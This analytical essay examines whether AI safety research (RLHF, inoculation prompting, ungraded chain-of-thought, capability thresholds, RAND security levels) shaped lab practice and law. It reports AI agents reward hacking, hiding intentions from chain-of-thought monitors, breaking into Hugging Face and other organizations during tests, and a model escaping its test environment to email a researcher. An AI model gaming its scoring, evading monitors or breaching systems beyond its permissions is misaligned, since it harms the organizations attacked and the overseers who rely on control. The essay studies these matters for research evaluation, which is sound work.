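A manager who cared only about sales would have had good reason to approve the InstructGPT project, because a model that ignores its instructions is a bad product. By 2022, customers were using OpenAI's language models in hundreds of applications, and the InstructGPT team trained on prompts that users had typed into the company's own service.

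This rival explanation cannot account for the start of the work, because OpenAI opened GPT-3 to outside developers in June 2020, three years after Christiano's paper. But customers' complaints about GPT-3 could easily explain why the company moved the method from a research team into its products. In Zaks's terms, the two explanations are congruent, because safety researchers had developed the method for their own reasons and the company then found a need for it.

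University research is another rival explanation. Christiano and his colleagues cited earlier academic papers on learning from people's preferences, including a formal framework from 2012, so the basic idea did not begin with them. They may have added evidence that it was affordable. Christiano recalls that before 2017 most machine learning researchers he talked to thought it impractical to train AI on expensive human evaluations. An estimated cost of $36 was a good answer to that objection, at least for simple games.

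#### Would it have happened anyway?

Christiano wrote that somebody was certain to use RLHF sooner or later, and that his team used it before it had much commercial importance. He thought that John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. He valued the early start because it let researchers move on to harder problems sooner.

He was in a position to know, but he also had a motive for this testimony. Critics had accused him of speeding up the development of dangerous AI, and "it would have happened anyway" is a defense against that charge. It also gives up credit, which researchers usually like to keep. Fairfield and Charman would ask how likely he was to write this if the work had in fact been necessary. Given the criticism, it wouldn't have been very surprising, so his overall judgment is a straw in the wind. His specific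 reasons are more useful because other people can check them.

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, one commenter argued that no laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF system before ChatGPT, apart from Anthropic, which employed many of the same people. He wanted to see teams elsewhere whose work did not derive from Christiano's.

Independent adopters would provide the right evidence, but there may be very few of them. DeepMind staff co-wrote the 2017 paper, and Irving moved there later. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager in 2017 and urged him to use real human judgments instead of simulated ones, went on to lead Anthropic. OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic are therefore not three independent adopters. The shortage of independent adopters doesn't prove that the work was necessary, either. Once a good method is public, few people have reason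 to invent it again, so we can't observe how long others would have taken to invent it themselves.

The commenters also looked for comparisons between models with and without RLHF. OpenAI had two similar models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and only the second went through reinforcement learning against a model of human preferences. Christiano thought the difference in quality was real but modest. The comparison is imperfect because OpenAI may have trained the two models on different data. Also, text-davinci-002 had learned from the outputs that human reviewers rated highest, so whether it counts as trained on human preferences depends on how one words the claim.

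Microsoft's Bing chatbot, nicknamed Sydney, behaved badly with users in early 2023. An outsider guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and some commenters relied on that guess to treat Sydney's behavior as evidence that a usable product needs RLHF. Christiano replied that Microsoft had probably trained the model poorly. His evidence was that Sydney repeated itself in ways that earlier models without RLHF did not.

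This dispute matters less to the stronger claim than it seems to. If RLHF made assistants fit to sell, companies had a large financial incentive to find it, which makes product demand a stronger rival explanation. If other methods would have worked nearly as well, companies might have gone without RLHF for longer, but its absence would have made less difference.

Companies would probably have eventually trained assistants on human preferences without the 2017 work. The work more likely than not led them to do so sooner, since OpenAI already had a working team and several years of experience when it had a product to improve. Nobody has good evidence of how much sooner. Christiano guessed that all his work at OpenAI, including early language model training, had brought powerful AI forward by a few days, but that guess is about the pace of the whole field, not about when companies would have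 adopted this method.

### Asking for bad behavior in training

A model that learns to "reward hack" earns a good score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. For example, it might write code that passes the visible test but fails on everything else. Researchers worry about this partly because of emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behavior starts to misbehave in unrelated conversations.

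In inoculation prompting, the developer adds an instruction asking for the bad behavior to the training examples, then leaves it out when people use the model. The idea is that a model told to cheat can produce cheating answers without changing its general character, because the instruction already explains them.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on mathematics answers written in Spanish and capital letters. When they added "You always speak in Spanish" to the training examples, the model later answered other questions in English but still often in capitals. In three other experiments, telling the model during training that it was malicious and evil greatly reduced emergent misalignment.

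Another team published a paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting* (Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues, 2025), in the same month. They trained a small open model on programming solutions that all cheated. When the training prompts included an instruction to cheat, the model later cheated less and solved more problems than one trained without the instruction. Two of the four instructions they tried left the model better at solving problems than it had been before training.

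#### Who had the idea first?

Tan's team worked at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research organization that does not help build commercial models. The work published leading up to October 2025 suggests but does not show that the team's paper gave Anthropic the idea, as a funder of the team might claim.

| Date | Work | Overlap with the October papers |
|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | The paper that named emergent misalignment, whose authors found that training on insecure code did less harm if the user had asked for it for teaching purposes | Daniel Tan and Niels Warncke, later of Tan's team, are authors |
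| July 2025 | "Preventative steering", which changes a model's internal activity during training for a similar purpose | Henry Sleight, later of Wichers's team, is an author |
| October 2025 | The two inoculation papers, and a third on a similar method in reinforcement learning | Wichers and two of his co-authors also wrote the third |

The evidence for Tan's team goes back further, because the teaching example is close to an early version of the idea and two of the team helped discover it. But the paper with that example was public from February, so anyone could have built on it.

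Each October team describes the other's work as concurrent. Tan's team also thanks Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher who co-wrote the other paper, for feedback, so the two groups were in touch before publication. The claim that Anthropic learned from Tan's team therefore passes a hoop test, but so does the claim that Tan's team learned from Anthropic.

At least the source of the name is clear. In a post on October 16, Wichers and colleagues credit Tan's team with proposing it. Researchers seldom give away credit for naming their own technique, so the post is smoking-gun evidence for this small claim. It also suggests how quickly one team can influence another before publication, because the name was already in the title of Wichers's paper.

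An investigator would want to know when each team ran its first experiment. Wichers's team released its code, and the code's revision history might show when that team ran its first, if the team published the full history.

Even outside and internal work are hard to separate. Of the eleven authors on Wichers's paper, two were Anthropic staff and two were in a fellowship program that Anthropic runs. The other seven came from outside the company, five from MATS, a training program for safety researchers, and two from Redwood Research and Constellation. Project Hindsight and TRACES showed how much a result can depend on such labels. If the paper counts as Anthropic's own, then Anthropic developed the method in parallel with outsiders, but if it counts as mostly outside work, then outsiders developed the method both times.

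#### Did it reach commercial models?

The October papers can't establish the more important claim, that this research changed how Anthropic trains the models it sells. Wichers's team used open models, most of them small, and Tan's team used open models and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Both studied supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to imitate answers the developer supplies. Reward hacking is mainly a problem in reinforcement learning, where a model finds the cheat without being shown it, and both teams left that setting for later work. Neither the papers nor the October post reports using the method on Claude, Anthropic's own model.

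A statement by Anthropic that it trains Claude this way would pass the hoop test for adoption, but it would not show whose work persuaded the company. Marks and Fabien Roger, the other Anthropic author, had their own results and could share them with colleagues in person, so they are the more direct route of influence. The exact instruction might help distinguish the routes. An instruction that asked only for code that passes the visible test would resemble Wichers's, while one that described the model as malicious would resemble Tan's, whose team found that mentioning malice worked better than mentioning evil.

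Outsiders might also look for traces in the finished model. Tan's team found that some instructions could still bring out the bad behavior in an inoculated model. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found the same in Qwen2.5 models. The prompts that brought the behavior back most strongly were those that put the model into an internal state similar to its state during inoculated training. The paper concludes that inoculation prompting makes a behavior less common by default but does not make it inaccessible, though it studied only two behaviors and its evidence is correlational.

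If a model seldom cheats unprompted but cheats readily when told that cheating is fine, that would be straw-in-the-wind evidence for the claim. The behavior fits the claim, but an obedient model might do the same without any inoculation, and outsiders cannot see the internal states of a commercial model.

A fall in cheating from one commercial model to the next would be no better as evidence, because developers have other remedies. *Mitigating Reward Hacking with RL Training Interventions* compared inoculation with two of them, penalizing detected cheating runs and giving those runs a negative reward. Its best interventions performed about as well as training in an environment with no loophole. A developer could therefore reduce cheating substantially without using inoculation.

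Anthropic also had its own reasons to change its training before October 2025. In a later post on models that blackmailed engineers in fictional scenarios, the company says the Claude 4 models were the first it had assessed for such problems during training. The assessment found several, and Anthropic concluded that its safety training needed improving. This rival explanation failed for the invented laboratory, but Anthropic says it had found problems itself, so the research may have supplied a remedy the company was already looking for.

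On this evidence, it is practically certain that outsiders named the method, and more likely than not that the two teams developed it in parallel while talking to each other. The papers do not support a claim that either of them changed Claude's training.

### Leaving written reasoning ungraded

Many recent models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. People or other models can read it for signs that a model is planning to cheat. But if graders score the reasoning as well as the model's work during reinforcement learning, the model may learn to leave its bad intentions out of the text while still acting on them. Some laboratories therefore try to keep graders from scoring the chain of thought.

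In a March 2025 paper, OpenAI researchers recommended against putting strong training pressure directly on the chain of thought. In a July paper, about forty researchers from several laboratories and institutes asked developers to consider how their training choices affect the readability of a model's reasoning. Someone might credit these papers with starting OpenAI's practice of avoiding such pressure.

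The two papers could not have started the practice of leaving the chain of thought free of training to comply with company policy or please users. OpenAI had already described it in September 2024, six months before the earlier paper, when it announced o1, its first reasoning model. It explained that it wanted to be able to monitor the chain of thought and therefore could not train it in those ways. The claim that a paper started a practice fails a hoop test if the practice came first.

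The date rules out the claim about the two publications, but not a broader claim about safety research in general. OpenAI's own staff wrote the March paper and may have begun the work behind it well before they published, just as the aid organization in Amman worked from a draft of the toolkit. Older arguments for reading a model's reasoning may also have reached the people who designed o1. Supporting the broader claim would require evidence from before September 2024.

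OpenAI had another possible motive in 2024 for leaving its models' raw reasoning alone. It chose to hide that reasoning from users, citing competitive advantage as one of its reasons. A company that does not show customers the reasoning has less need to train it to be polite, so OpenAI may have given up very little by leaving it alone for safety.

#### Did the papers help it spread?

The dates are consistent with the claim that the 2025 papers helped the practice spread. The evidence differs depending on whether "spread" means that more laboratories adopted the practice, that more of them said publicly that they used it, or that they began to check whether it was working.

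Anthropic published its system card for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025. On December 5, it added a paragraph to make clear that it had continued its practice of not training on the chain of thought. The word "continued" means that the practice was older than the paragraph, so December 5 is only the date of disclosure, as with the invented system card. The addition suggests that Anthropic expected readers to care, which is slight evidence that interest in the practice had grown since the papers appeared. The changelog does not list the papers as a reason.

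A public rule can also differ from what happens in training. In May 2026, OpenAI announced that some graders had accidentally scored the chain of thought in a limited part of its training, and that this had affected released models. In the announcement, which CommunityOne's *Accidental CoT Grading Analysis* reproduces, OpenAI said that it avoids penalizing misaligned reasoning during reinforcement learning. OpenAI had fixed the faulty grading and found no clear evidence that its models' reasoning had become harder to monitor. *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, by a reviewer at the outside safety organization Redwood Research, mostly agrees with OpenAI's analysis.

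Anyone who relied on the 2024 statement alone would have wrongly concluded that OpenAI never graded its models' reasoning. But OpenAI's admission that it had is also evidence that the rule mattered to the company, because a laboratory that saw the rule only as good publicity would have had little reason to look for violations, let alone publish them. The admission doesn't show whether OpenAI cared because of the papers or because of the reasons it already had in 2024.

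The best evidence for the papers' influence concerns measurement. The July 2025 paper recommended that developers test how well a monitor could follow their models' reasoning and put the results in system cards. OpenAI later did something very similar. Its *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability* defined monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of an agent's behavior, such as whether it was deceiving anyone, and reported that reinforcement learning at current scales did not appear to reduce it meaningfully. OpenAI then released data and code so that other developers could run the tests, and added results to existing system cards for several models, from o3 to GPT-5.4.

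The match between the request and the response is fairly specific, since companies seldom add a new kind of result to old safety reports. Suppose there was a 0.50 chance that OpenAI would do this if the paper influenced it and a 0.20 chance otherwise. With a prior of 0.50, the match would raise confidence in the claim to 0.71. A figure as low as 0.20 is hard to defend, though, because OpenAI staff helped to write the July paper and may have been asking for something they already meant to do. If that figure were 0.35, confidence would rise only to 0.59.

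| Claim | Deciding evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The 2025 papers started the practice at OpenAI | OpenAI's September 2024 statement | Rejected |
| They led Anthropic to adopt it | Anthropic describes the practice as continuing, with no starting date or reason | No support either way |
| They encouraged laboratories to state the practice publicly | Anthropic's paragraph of December 2025 | Slight support |
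| They encouraged OpenAI to measure and report monitorability | The resemblance between the request and what OpenAI did | More likely than not |

A better test of how the practice spread would use a developer with no authors on the 2025 papers. If it began to leave its models' reasoning ungraded after July 2025 and cited the papers as its reason in an internal message, that would be smoking-gun evidence that the papers caused the change. If a developer had written the same rule into its training plans in 2024, that would be further evidence that laboratories were reaching the conclusion on their own.

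### The break-ins of 2026

Between July 11 and 13, 2026, AI agents OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR, an outside organization that evaluates AI models, investigated and reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. On July 30, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organizations during badly configured tests going back to April.

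The companies then changed their training. OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused some of its reinforcement learning for two weeks. At the end of August, Anthropic described a pause of several weeks in its riskier training environments. OpenAI stopped more of its training in September, after an agent got past a restriction on its internet access.

These events are a strong rival explanation for anything the laboratories changed afterward. Suppose a paper published in June 2026 advised developers to cut agents off from the internet during training, and a laboratory did so in September. The paper came first, its advice matches the change, and staff had probably read it. Normally that would be good evidence that the paper influenced the laboratory, but a laboratory whose agents had just broken into another company could have thought of cutting off internet access without the paper.

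The incidents make it less likely that a laboratory needed the paper to make the change, according to the formula for the probability of causation. Suppose that in a quiet year 20 percent of laboratories would make the change with such a paper and 5 percent without it. A laboratory that made the change would then have needed the paper with a probability of at least 0.75. If the rates after a break-in were 90 percent with the paper and 80 percent without it, that probability would be between 0.11 and 0.22. These rates are invented, but any plausible ones would also give a lower probability after a break-in, because the incidents raise the rate at which laboratories act without the paper.

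When a company learned of an incident matters more than when the public did. Anthropic's breaches began in April, and its staff may have known of some of them before July 30. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* also mentions an earlier incident, in which Anthropic withheld its most capable model after it escaped its test environment and emailed a researcher. July 2026 is therefore a reasonable starting point for this rival explanation at OpenAI, but the starting point at Anthropic may be some months earlier.

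The incidents cannot explain InstructGPT, the October 2025 papers or OpenAI's admission in May 2026 that it had accidentally graded its models' reasoning, because all of these came first. They could help explain later statements about reasoning. METR's investigators studied the agents' reasoning as well as their actions, and an engineer who saw this would have a new reason to keep reasoning readable, regardless of what anyone had published in 2025.

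Research and the incidents may also have combined to cause the change. METR concluded that the agents mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the test scored them, which is close to what reward hacking researchers had warned about. A laboratory might have ignored those warnings until the break-in and then turned to the researchers' remedies because they were ready to use. The break-in would then explain why it acted that summer, and the research might explain which remedy it chose.

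An investigator could test this by looking for details that a break-in would not suggest, such as the exact wording of a training instruction from one paper. A training plan dated before July 11 that already included the change would be stronger evidence, since it would show that the laboratory had planned the change before the attack on Hugging Face.

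## Did safety research change AI policy? Cases from 2023 to 2026

Safety policies leave a better public record than training decisions. Companies publish them with dates and version numbers, and often thank the people who helped. Legislatures keep successive drafts of a bill. But a fairly small group of people wrote the research, advised the companies and talked to governments, so when two documents resemble each other, it can be hard to tell who borrowed from whom.

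Two ideas are distinctive enough to trace through these records. One is that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and tie their safeguards to the results. The other is the research organization RAND's numbered scale for protecting models from theft.

### Thresholds for dangerous capabilities

A capability threshold is the point at which a model needs new safeguards because it can do something dangerous enough to require them, such as guide a novice through making a biological weapon. A developer that uses thresholds tests its models for such abilities and decides in advance which protections it needs before it trains or releases a model with those abilities.

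| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) and elsewhere propose testing models for dangerous capabilities |
| July 2023 | Several AI companies make voluntary safety commitments to the White House |
| September 19, 2023 | Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy takes effect |
| September 26, 2023 | ARC Evals, which later became METR, publishes its own proposal for such policies |
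| December 18, 2023 | OpenAI publishes its Preparedness Framework |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind publishes its Frontier Safety Framework |
| Later in May 2024 | AI companies sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul |
| By early 2026 | The EU has a code of practice for AI developers, and California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act) have passed laws |

Showing that safety research led to SB 53 requires separate evidence for each step by which the idea reached lawmakers, whether it went to them directly from researchers or passed first to one company and then to other companies.

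### From researchers to Anthropic

Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues (2023), in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*, listed nine dangerous capabilities, including cyberattacks, deception and a model's ability to spread copies of itself. They wanted developers to use test results when deciding about training, release and security, and to delay or pause a training run if the results were worrying enough.

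METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), published under the name ARC Evals, came closer to a policy that a company could adopt. It proposed that each developer state which capabilities it could not safely handle, which protections it relied on, how it would test its models, what it would do if a model proved too capable in testing, and how outsiders could check. Anthropic's policy did much of this through "AI Safety Levels" (ASLs). Anthropic's models at the time were at ASL-2, and the company promised to pause scaling whenever its models outgrew its ability to meet the next level's safety requirements.

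ARC Evals published its proposal a week after Anthropic published its policy, but as with the draft toolkit in Amman, the publication dates do not rule out influence. Anthropic (2023) wrote that its commitments were "in the spirit of" a framework that ARC Evals and Paul Christiano were still developing.

When it announced the policy, Anthropic credited ARC Evals with "originating and spearheading" the broader framework, "which inspired our approach". The acknowledgment is hard to dismiss as courtesy, because Anthropic was giving another organization credit for an idea it hoped to be known for. Suppose there was a 0.50 chance that Anthropic would write this if ARC Evals had influenced the policy and a 0.02 chance if ARC Evals had contributed nothing. The ratio is 25, which raises confidence in ARC Evals' influence from an initial 0.50 to 0.96. The similar thanks in the policy itself add almost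 nothing, since the same company issued both documents at the same time. Anthropic's tests for whether a model could survive and copy itself without human help are more specific evidence, because it developed them in consultation with Christiano and ARC Evals.

The link from the May 2023 paper is much weaker. Anthropic's opening acknowledgment does not mention the paper, though Anthropic certainly knew of it, since Christiano and Anthropic's Jack Clark were among its authors. The definitions of catastrophe are similar: Shevlane and colleagues had in mind tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, and Anthropic wrote of thousands of deaths or the same dollar figure. This similarity is a straw in the wind, because the dollar figure is a round number and the deaths differ by a factor of ten. The paper may also have reported an idea rather than started one, since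 Shevlane and colleagues wrote that work on such tests was already underway.

#### Biosafety levels and government pressure

Anthropic loosely modeled its levels on the US government's biosafety levels, which set stricter rules for handling more dangerous organisms. This explains why its levels are numbered and add precautions at each step. But as Anthropic pointed out, the highest biosafety levels cover pathogens that already exist, while its own higher levels were for systems nobody had built. It therefore had to promise to define ASL-4 before it trained an ASL-3 model.

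One of the policy's five sample tasks was to write a worm that spreads to undefended machines, an idea that would not come from laboratory rules for viruses. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and it crossed the threshold if it passed at least half of the tasks. The biosafety precedent and ARC Evals's research are congruent explanations in Zaks's sense, because they account for different parts of the policy.

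Government pressure is a more serious rival explanation. Anthropic's acknowledgment also mentions emerging policy proposals in the UK, the EU and the US, and the company's ASL-2 measures overlapped substantially with its July promises to the White House. Some of the companies' promises to the White House already covered testing for self-replication.

Anthropic later gave the British government a slightly different account from the one in its announcement. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, the company welcomed the government's support for such policies, agreed that they were key, hoped that every leading developer would adopt them, and added, "This motivated the publication of our Responsible Scaling Policy". "This" could mean the government's support or Anthropic's own hopes, and a company writing to a government has a reason to leave that ambiguous.

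The government's interest may itself have come from the research. On September 26, 2023, METR linked to a press release from a California state senator and a speech by Michelle Donelan, the British technology secretary, that discussed responsible scaling. METR had also been "consulting with several parties" about the idea. If those parties included Donelan's officials, her speech was a step between the research and Anthropic's policy. If her officials had the idea first, the speech is evidence for a rival explanation. Dated notes of the meetings would show which explanation is right.

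It is practically certain that ARC Evals contributed to Anthropic's policy. It is much less clear whether Anthropic would have written something similar without ARC Evals, since the company had already made promises to the White House and had a precedent in biosafety.

### From Anthropic to its competitors

In a review of its policy, Anthropic (2026) wrote that the policy "did encourage other AI companies to adopt somewhat similar standards", and that OpenAI and Google DeepMind did so within a few months. OpenAI took three months and Google DeepMind took eight. Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top" and has an interest in reporting that it did. It also admitted in the review that some of its hopes had failed, which makes the claim somewhat more credible, but it had no inside knowledge of why its competitors acted.

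Most of the public evidence that Anthropic's policy prompted OpenAI's framework is about timing. Two OpenAI employees, Jade Leung and Daniel Kokotajlo, had co-written the May 2023 paper, so people at the company knew the basic idea four months before Anthropic adopted it. ARC Evals predicted in September that more than one developer would have a reasonably strong policy within a few months. The prediction came true, but ARC Evals was advising on such policies and may have known what developers were planning. An OpenAI outline of the framework from before September 19, 2023, would be strong evidence against Anthropic's influence, while an October email proposing to match Anthropic's policy would support it.

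There is better evidence for Google DeepMind. A footnote in the first version of its *Frontier Safety Framework* cites a British government paper, ARC Evals, Anthropic and OpenAI. The company also thanked METR for its expertise on "Responsible Capability Scaling", the British government's name for the idea. Eight of the ten Google DeepMind researchers who wrote the May 2023 paper are listed as having developed, led or contributed to the framework.

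The testing schedules also match. Both companies measured progress in "effective compute", which is roughly the computing power needed to build an equally capable model without recent improvements in methods.

| | Anthropic, September 2023 | Google DeepMind, May 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Tests after growth in effective compute of | 4 times | 6 times |
| Tests after further work on a model | Every 3 months | Every 3 months of fine-tuning |
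| Margin before the dangerous level | A safety buffer of 6 times | A safety buffer of 6 times, or 3 months of fine-tuning |

Biosafety rules would not produce this combination of interval, unit and margin, and a minister's speech probably would not either. Three months is an obvious interval to choose, but the shared unit and the margin of six are harder to explain by chance. They could still have a common source. ARC Evals published sample language for company policies alongside its proposal, so an investigator should check that language for the same terms before crediting Anthropic.

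Google DeepMind's framework had at least four influences, so the evidence passes a smoking-gun test for the claim that this body of work contributed, but not for the claim that any one document was necessary. The timing is also consistent with government pressure, since the company published the framework days before the Seoul summit.

Adoption by companies with no authors on the 2023 paper is better evidence of how far the idea spread. METR (2025) compared twelve company policies, nine of them published after the first three. An updated version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists nine companies with capability thresholds, including Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. Nvidia and Cohere are not on that list, and METR noted that they emphasized risks in particular domains. A developer could therefore publish a safety policy without thresholds, which is slight evidence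 that those who used them had learned from the earlier policies. But most of these companies made the Seoul commitments before publishing their policies, and those commitments could explain why they have a policy at all.

### From companies to governments

The first version of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2024) described how the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind filled in the high-level aims of the Seoul commitments. All three frameworks predate the commitments, so the companies could have shaped them. Governments could equally have shaped both the frameworks and the commitments, since British officials were already promoting such frameworks in 2023. Only the drafts exchanged before the summit would distinguish these explanations.

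The main public testimony about the laws comes from people who favored the idea. Anthropic wrote that the principles behind the voluntary policies had helped to inform early AI policy, naming SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU code. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, from the research organization GovAI (the Centre for the Governance of AI), also calls such frameworks a foundation for the three. Two authors of the May 2023 paper worked at GovAI, so it isn't a fully independent source. A legislator's statement that the voluntary policies had informed her own bill would be better evidence.

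Anthropic described the laws as requiring developers to create and publish frameworks for assessing and managing catastrophic risks. A law can do this without requiring a pause or any particular threshold. It is therefore easier to support the claim that research helped make such frameworks legally mandatory than the claim that it made ARC Evals's full proposal mandatory.

Matching text alone doesn't show that research shaped policy, because the borrowing went in both directions. METR (2025) published a sample company framework that drew mainly on the EU code, and an older version based on the code's third draft. An investigator who found the same sentence in METR's sample and in the code might credit METR with a sentence that EU drafters wrote. By 2026, companies were also writing frameworks to comply with the law, and Google DeepMind cited Anthropic's compliance framework for SB 53 among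 its sources. Text by researchers or companies can show that they influenced a law only if it predates the law's first draft.

The idea could have reached California without passing through any company, because a state senator was discussing responsible scaling within a week of Anthropic's policy taking effect. As an illustration, suppose the links from ARC Evals to Anthropic, from Anthropic to other companies, and from companies to lawmakers have probabilities of 0.96, 0.70 and 0.60, which gives the whole route a probability of about 0.40. If there was also an independent 0.30 chance that researchers influenced lawmakers directly, the probability that the research contributed by either route would be 0.58. An investigator who tested only the route through the companies would understate the research's influence.

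| Link | Best public evidence | Result | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 paper to ARC Evals and Anthropic | Shared authors and a similar definition of catastrophe | Timing and overlap only | Drafts of ARC Evals's framework from before and after the paper |
| ARC Evals to Anthropic | Anthropic's acknowledgment and joint work on tests | Passes a smoking-gun test | For necessity, Anthropic's plans from before it consulted ARC Evals |
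| Anthropic to OpenAI | A three-month gap and Anthropic's own claim | Mostly timing | OpenAI's first outline, with its date |
| Earlier work to Google DeepMind | Citations, thanks, shared staff and a similar testing schedule | Passes a smoking-gun test, but the shares are unclear | Comments on successive drafts |
| Company policies to the Seoul commitments | Three detailed policies came first | Timing alone | Drafts exchanged before the summit |
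| Company policies to the EU code | Claims by Anthropic and GovAI | Timing and interested testimony | The first draft, with the submissions its authors had received |
| Company policies to SB 53 and the RAISE Act | The same claims, plus early interest from a California senator | Timing and interested testimony | Legislative staff's memos and the earliest bill text |

The evidence in the last two rows may be the easiest to improve, because public bodies, unlike OpenAI, often have to keep their drafts and correspondence and sometimes have to release them on request.

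### RAND's security levels

A model's weights are the numbers that encode what it has learned, and anyone who steals them can use the model without the developer's restrictions. To study how to protect them, RAND researchers (2024) interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at leading AI companies. They estimated which methods of theft attackers with different resources could use, and described five security levels (SL1 to SL5). *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, explains SL1 as protection against amateurs, SL3 as protection against criminal syndicates or insiders, and SL5 as protection for the priority target of a state's hackers.

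A numbered scale helps an investigator trace where it was adopted because people who adopt it tend to keep the numbers. But a search for "SL-3" also finds Anthropic's "ASL-3", which belongs to a different scale. In Google DeepMind's first framework, a search for "L3" finds RAND's L3 close to "SLSA Build L3", a level in a standard for software supply chains.

| Date | Document | What it takes from RAND |
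|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | Anthropic's first policy | Security commitments based on a forthcoming RAND report |
| May 17, 2024 | Google DeepMind's first framework | Its own levels 1 to 4, described as roughly RAND's L3 to L5 |
| February 2026 | Anthropic's explanation of its rewritten policy | RAND's judgment that SL5 is "currently not possible" |
| April 2026 | Google DeepMind's framework, version 3.1 | RAND's levels as security goals, plus a new "Security Level 2+" |

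RAND's final report came out too late to have caused the first two entries. RAND's newsletter *One Way to Make AI More Secure* announced the report as new on May 30, 2024. *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, a record in the AGORA database of AI policy documents, dates the framework 13 days earlier. Google DeepMind had worked from RAND's 2023 interim report, and Anthropic had consulted that report's authors before they published it. The claim should therefore name RAND's project as the cause rather than the 2024 report.

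The project influenced the companies' documents beyond reasonable doubt, since both companies cite it and the label "RAND L4" would not have arisen independently. It is harder to say who supplied the content. RAND's researchers said they gathered and synthesized existing knowledge, partly from the companies' own security staff. They thanked Vijay Bolina, who co-wrote the May 2023 paper at Google DeepMind and later contributed to the company's framework. Some of the measures may have gone from the companies to RAND and back again. A company security plan from before the interviews would show which ones.

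#### New words or better security?

Developers have their own reasons to protect weights, which are expensive to produce and valuable to competitors, and RAND itself noted that this commercial motive had always existed. Nevo, the report's lead author, told VentureBeat that models might have significant national security importance within two years, which would give developers a further reason even if no one had devised a scale. A company would probably use RAND's numbers whether it had tightened its security because of RAND or only wanted a convenient way to describe what it was already doing. Use of the numbers therefore has a likelihood ratio near 1 for the claim that security improved.

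Google DeepMind's 2026 framework is closer to RAND's vocabulary than its 2024 framework was, but it gives outsiders less detail about what each level requires in practice. In 2024 the company listed measures for each of its own levels, such as hardened workstations and processors that keep data encrypted while in use, and added the nearest RAND level as a guide. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) uses RAND's levels as its scale. In a footnote, the company says it means RAND's goals and principles, not the concrete measures in RAND's report, and quotes the report's statement that those measures are not a compliance standard.

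Google DeepMind also changed RAND's scale. Its Level 2+ starts from SL2 and adds protection against insiders and well-resourced attackers who are not states. The company recommends this level for models that could substantially help with biological or cyber attacks. It explains that the people who would gain most from a model's help with weapons are unlikely to have the theft capabilities that RAND calls OC3. RAND's vocabulary therefore helped the company justify not recommending a higher level, which is an influence on its reasoning, though perhaps not one that RAND's funders intended.

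RAND did not design the scale for models that speed up AI research, but Google DeepMind applies it to them because it considers the scale "the most useful reference in this area". This fits RAND's aim of providing a "shared language" for developers and policymakers. The evidence for the narrower claim that RAND supplied that language is about as strong as public documents can make it.

There is very little evidence about the laboratories' actual security. The speaker in *Security* guessed that most leading laboratories were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, and said that nobody states this publicly. Outside audits before and after a company adopted the scale would show whether its security had improved. A budget request for money to reach SL3 would be stronger evidence, because it would show that the company used RAND's work in a decision. For the EU code and the American laws, an investigator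 could search every draft for RAND's levels, since drafters may use a scale while negotiating and later replace it with their own description.

### A pledge that Anthropic dropped

In 2024 an evaluator could have correctly reported that ARC Evals had helped persuade Anthropic to promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), effective that May, still described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy potentially catastrophic models without adequate safeguards. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced it with a version without that pledge. The news site Semafor reported that month that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

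The pledge lasted 29 months. Its end does not make the original claim false, but it changes what a funder should conclude from it. It is accurate to say that ARC Evals helped bring about a pledge that was in force from September 2023 to February 2026, but it is now misleading to say that ARC Evals got Anthropic to commit to pausing.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite. Its tests had often failed to show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had become less interested in regulating AI, and some of the strictest safeguards might be impossible for one company acting alone. It illustrated the third reason by quoting RAND on SL5, so it used a report meant to promote stronger security to help justify a weaker promise. RAND's finding was probably not necessary, since Anthropic could have made the same point without it, but an evaluation that counted only improvements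 would miss the citation.

Competition is the obvious rival explanation for the rewrite, and it overlaps with Anthropic's third reason. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix called "Commitments Related to Competitors". But ARC Evals had already allowed for competitors in 2023. It suggested that a developer might in some circumstances keep scaling if its rivals' progress was too dangerous, provided it told its staff, board and the authorities that it was doing so and that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anyone who credits ARC Evals with the pledge should therefore check whether its proposal was as firm as the version Anthropic first adopted.

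Other parts of the policy lasted longer. Anthropic wrote that needing to meet its ASL-3 standard led it to develop better classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. It put its ASL-3 safeguards into effect in May 2025. Anthropic treats similar classifiers at other companies as a sign of its influence. But the similarity could just as easily be because every developer was responding to the same risk, in which case Anthropic might have built its own classifiers without the policy. A dated engineering plan that listed the ASL-3 deadline as the reason for the work would help decide between these explanations.

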